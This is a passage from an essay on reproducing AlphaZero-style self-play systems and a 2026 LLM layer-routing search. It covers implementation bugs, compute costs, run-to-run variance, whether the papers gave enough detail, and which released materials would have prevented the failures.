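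Much of that time went on a mistake in scaling the rewards and images. It took a couple of months to find, partly because the network that predicted the rewards looked accurate throughout. A multithreading bug went unnoticed for several months because the programmer had ignored a small, unexplained decline in speed. Correcting another error broke the training completely, and settings that had seemed reliable worked in only one run out of three. People reimplementing AlphaZero would probably have lost months to such problems even if computation had been free.

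Tree search adds work that most other algorithms, such as PPO and the Atari algorithm DQN, avoid. Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) argue in *LightZero* that complex implementations have greatly restricted the use of tree-search methods, because these methods run many simulations every time the agent acts. Their open-source library offers nine related algorithms and splits training into four modules. One module contains a limiter on the ratio of new data to training, the balance that Leela's volunteers got wrong in 2018. Such a library saves programming time, but the games still take as much computation as before.

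Self-play also provides no fixed score for measuring progress. Someone who rebuilds an Atari player can compare its score with the published figure after the first run. In self-play, both sides have the same strength, so the average result is even however well the program plays. Developers can see progress only by testing the network against older networks or outside opponents, and an error that all the networks share shows up only against outside opponents, as Minigo's developers discovered.

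AlphaZero is easier to reproduce than robotics research in one respect, because the rules of chess and Go are exact and public, and everyone agrees on what counts as a win. A robotics researcher who gets a different result may have to work out whether a different version of the physics simulator caused it.

### Why nobody knows how much full runs vary

The main evidence on how much full-scale runs vary comes from DeepMind, which reported that its independent AlphaZero runs reached similar performance. This is reassuring, but a few successes can't rule out occasional failure. Even if five out of five runs succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

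Outsiders could hardly measure this variation between runs at full scale. ELF OpenGo's full run took 88 GPU-years, so 100 such runs, the number in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiment, would take 8,800. Even a smaller experiment would need a lot of computation. Suppose that runs of the same program differ with a standard deviation of 50 Elo, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change that adds 50 Elo. The team would need about 16 runs with the change and 16 without. That is about 2,800 GPU-years at the scale of ELF's run, or 45 at the scale of KataGo's second run. The standard deviation of 50 Elo is a guess, because nobody has measured the true value.

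Even a team that can afford another training run usually changes something, because it wants a stronger player. Minigo's developers trained many networks on the full-size board, but they changed settings between runs and sometimes during them. Repeating a run with the same settings would have helped them measure how much of each difference was due to chance, but it probably wouldn't have given them a better program.

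Playing strength also varies within a run, so two runs are comparable only if researchers use the same rule to choose which networks to compare. Training ten networks per setting is feasible for Connect Four, but there is little reason to expect the same amount of variation in a long Go run.

### Did the papers give enough detail?

One reading of this history is that the papers were inadequate. Leela's and Minigo's developers spent years on repairs, some of which they could make only after DeepMind answered questions in December 2018. If a competent team can't reproduce a result from its description, the description is presumably incomplete.

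In *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) take almost the opposite view. They present Leela Chess Zero as a model for checking results when a company keeps its code private. Volunteers launched the project in late 2017. Its engine beat a grandmaster for the first time in April 2018 and won a cup competition against the best conventional engines in February 2019. They argue that such confirmation is harder to get than a rerun of released code but worth more, because it "leaves no question of the efficacy of the original contribution".

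The list of repairs only partly supports the first reading. Better papers would have prevented the confusion over temperature and the starting value of untried moves, and Minigo gained a lot of strength from correcting the starting value. But they wouldn't have prevented Leela's empty input planes, Minigo's faulty batch normalization or the stray factor in ELF's loss function, which were ordinary programming errors. DeepMind had also published how many games and training steps it used, and Leela's volunteers could have calculated from these that they were reusing each position far too often. Minigo was beating professionals before it had the right starting value, so that omission didn't stop it from becoming strong.

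Aske Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* that DeepMind's publications "provide enough detail for researchers to create their own versions". The edition is dated October 2026, but Plaat signed the preface in April 2020, so the judgement may be that old. It is clearly right for small games. One of Plaat's examples, AlphaZero General, began as part of a course project and plays games such as 6×6 Othello. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (2019) describes another program that a team wrote from the papers and extended to games with more than two players. Matching DeepMind's strength is much harder, however, and Plaat doesn't claim that the papers give enough detail for that.

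Successful independent reimplementations are good, though limited, evidence that the published method works. Outsiders who reran DeepMind's program would also have rerun any hidden bug or unreported trick that helped it. Teams that write their own programs are unlikely to reproduce the same bug or trick by chance, so when several of them succeed, the most likely explanation is the published method they share.

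The teams were not fully independent of DeepMind or of one another. Leela's developers used DeepMind's pseudocode and Matthew Lai's answers, Minigo's learned how to handle untried moves from a Leela forum, and Leela Zero trained partly on ELF's games. Teams that gave up probably published less than teams that succeeded. The successes support the broad claim about self-play much better than they support DeepMind's exact match results, since most of the programs differed from AlphaZero in some way.

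Tanksley and Wunsch also write that releasing the source code and the final trained network would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. That is true for checking how well AlphaZero plays, which would take one good computer, but not for checking that it learns to play this well from random moves, which would still require generating millions of games. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the network architecture layer by layer, so they are wrong that DeepMind withheld it.

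I think both readings are partly right. The papers gave outsiders enough detail to confirm that self-play produces superhuman Go, but not enough to rebuild DeepMind's program without guessing. Neither reading accounts well for failed reproductions. If every reimplementation had stayed weak, outsiders could not have told whether the method or their own code was at fault.

### A tree search rebuilt from seven lines

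A case from 2026 shows what can happen when an independent attempt does fail. A large language model passes every question through the same stack of layers in the same order. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked whether a trained model would answer better if it skipped some layers or ran some twice. They used Monte Carlo tree search to search for good layer sequences for individual mathematics questions, then trained a small network, the router, to predict a good sequence for a new question without searching. The method doesn't use self-play, but as with AlphaZero, outsiders had to rebuild an unreleased tree search.

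Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found Li and colleagues' code for training the router, but not the search code or the sequences the search had produced. Li and colleagues' paper described the search only in what Westerhoff's team call a seven-line pseudocode box. Westerhoff's team emailed Li and colleagues in July and August without success, and wrote their own version. After Westerhoff's team asked again in a public comment on the paper's review page, Li and colleagues released the search code, but still not its results.

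The two searches turned out to differ in many ways.

| | Rebuilt search | Released search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations per question | 200 | 100 |
| Times a layer can run | up to 5 | up to 2 |
| Random seed | a different one for each question | the same one for every question |
| Changes to several layers at once | at any step | at the first step only |
| Changes in the deepest sequence found (median) | 3 | 9 |

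The rebuilt search took its 200 simulations and limit of five from an earlier version of the paper, so even the stated values didn't match the code. In one test of the released search with a shared seed, a single sequence was a valid solution for 60.7% of the questions. When each question had its own seed, the most common sequence covered only 0.9%.

Most of the findings about the search still held up. With either version, combining skips and repeats worked better than using only one of them, and on most models harder questions needed repeats more often. One finding that did not hold up was Li and colleagues' report that 57.7% of the segments in successful sequences were a single layer long. The released search gave 70% to 81%, while the rebuilt one gave 21% to 38% on five of six models. Westerhoff and colleagues think this is because the released search can change several layers at once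 only at its first step. If so, the high share of single-layer segments was largely a product of the search rather than a property of language models.

The main result was that the router improved accuracy, but the reruns did not show that it did so by choosing layers. With the rebuilt search and a clearer prompt, the router's first choice was always the standard order, so accuracy did not improve. With the released search and the original prompt, accuracy improved on two of four models, but only on questions where the unmodified model had given no usable answer. That prompt told the model to put its answer in a box and showed a box containing the word "ANSWER". One model often copied that word, and another usually ran out of space before writing a box.

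The router had learned to repair the format. Using one fixed sequence for all questions of a given difficulty repaired it better than letting the router choose for each question. Adding a worked example, the sum 1 + 1, to the prompt worked better still. The example raised one model's accuracy on the easiest questions from 0.9% to 54.2%, and with it in the prompt, the router didn't improve any model. Westerhoff and colleagues still can't explain the gains that Li and colleagues reported for the other two models.

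Before the original code was released, the obvious objection was that the rebuilt search was wrong. With both versions available, Westerhoff and colleagues could swap one part at a time. They found that the search determined whether the router always chose the standard order, while the prompt determined whether the router gained anything. Someone who had only rerun the released code with the original prompt would have seen gains on two models and might have called it a partial success. Westerhoff and colleagues needed the independent setup to find where the gains came from, and they needed the original code to show that the independent setup wasn't simply broken.

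They could also be thorough because their experiments needed far less computation. Li and colleagues put their full search at about a day on 32 GPUs, roughly a thousandth of the computation in ELF OpenGo's full run. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated every search three times with different seeds, which no outside team has done with a full AlphaZero run.

### What each kind of release would have prevented

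DeepMind could have published several things besides the papers, and each would have helped with different failures.

| Material | Failures it could have prevented or exposed early | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Wrong value scale, wrong treatment of untried moves, unclear temperature and training targets | Bugs that others add when they move it to different hardware |
| Pseudocode in 2017 | Guesses about c_puct, the buffer and the learning-rate schedule | Input planes, parallel search, the scale of the values |
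| Trained networks | Errors in encoding the board, disputes about relative strength | Whether the training works |
| Training logs and self-play games | Overfitting, early resignation, a stalled value error | The cause of any difference |
| Test positions with visit counts | Mistakes in the search formula, virtual losses left in the tree | Errors in training |

Working code would have prevented the most problems, but Lai objected that it would take a lot of work to release. Test positions would have taken far less work. With the same network outputs, a search with one thread and no noise always produces the same visit counts, so DeepMind could have published a small tree with invented probabilities and values, along with the visit counts its search produced. The chess example with moves A, B and C would have been enough to expose the wrong value scale, because the next simulation goes to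 a different move on each scale.

Releasing training logs would also have been practical. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of much smaller reinforcement learning programs, comes with 4.7 gigabytes of seeds, training traces, records of each update and saved networks. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would take about 12 gigabytes at two bytes per move, if they were as long as Leela's. With visit counts for about 35 legal moves in each position, the total would be roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Leela's volunteers could have trained a network on those games and compared it with their own, which would have let them distinguish errors in training from errors in self-play.

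Even a complete release from DeepMind would not have reduced the compute that self-play requires or prevented race conditions in other people's programs. A team with a hundredth of DeepMind's hardware would still have had to work out which settings to change. Other teams could have used logs to estimate how much DeepMind's own results varied, but only if the logs covered several complete runs. Sharing code also carries a risk, because if every team had started from DeepMind's program, they would all have inherited its mistakes, and agreement between their results would not have revealed them.
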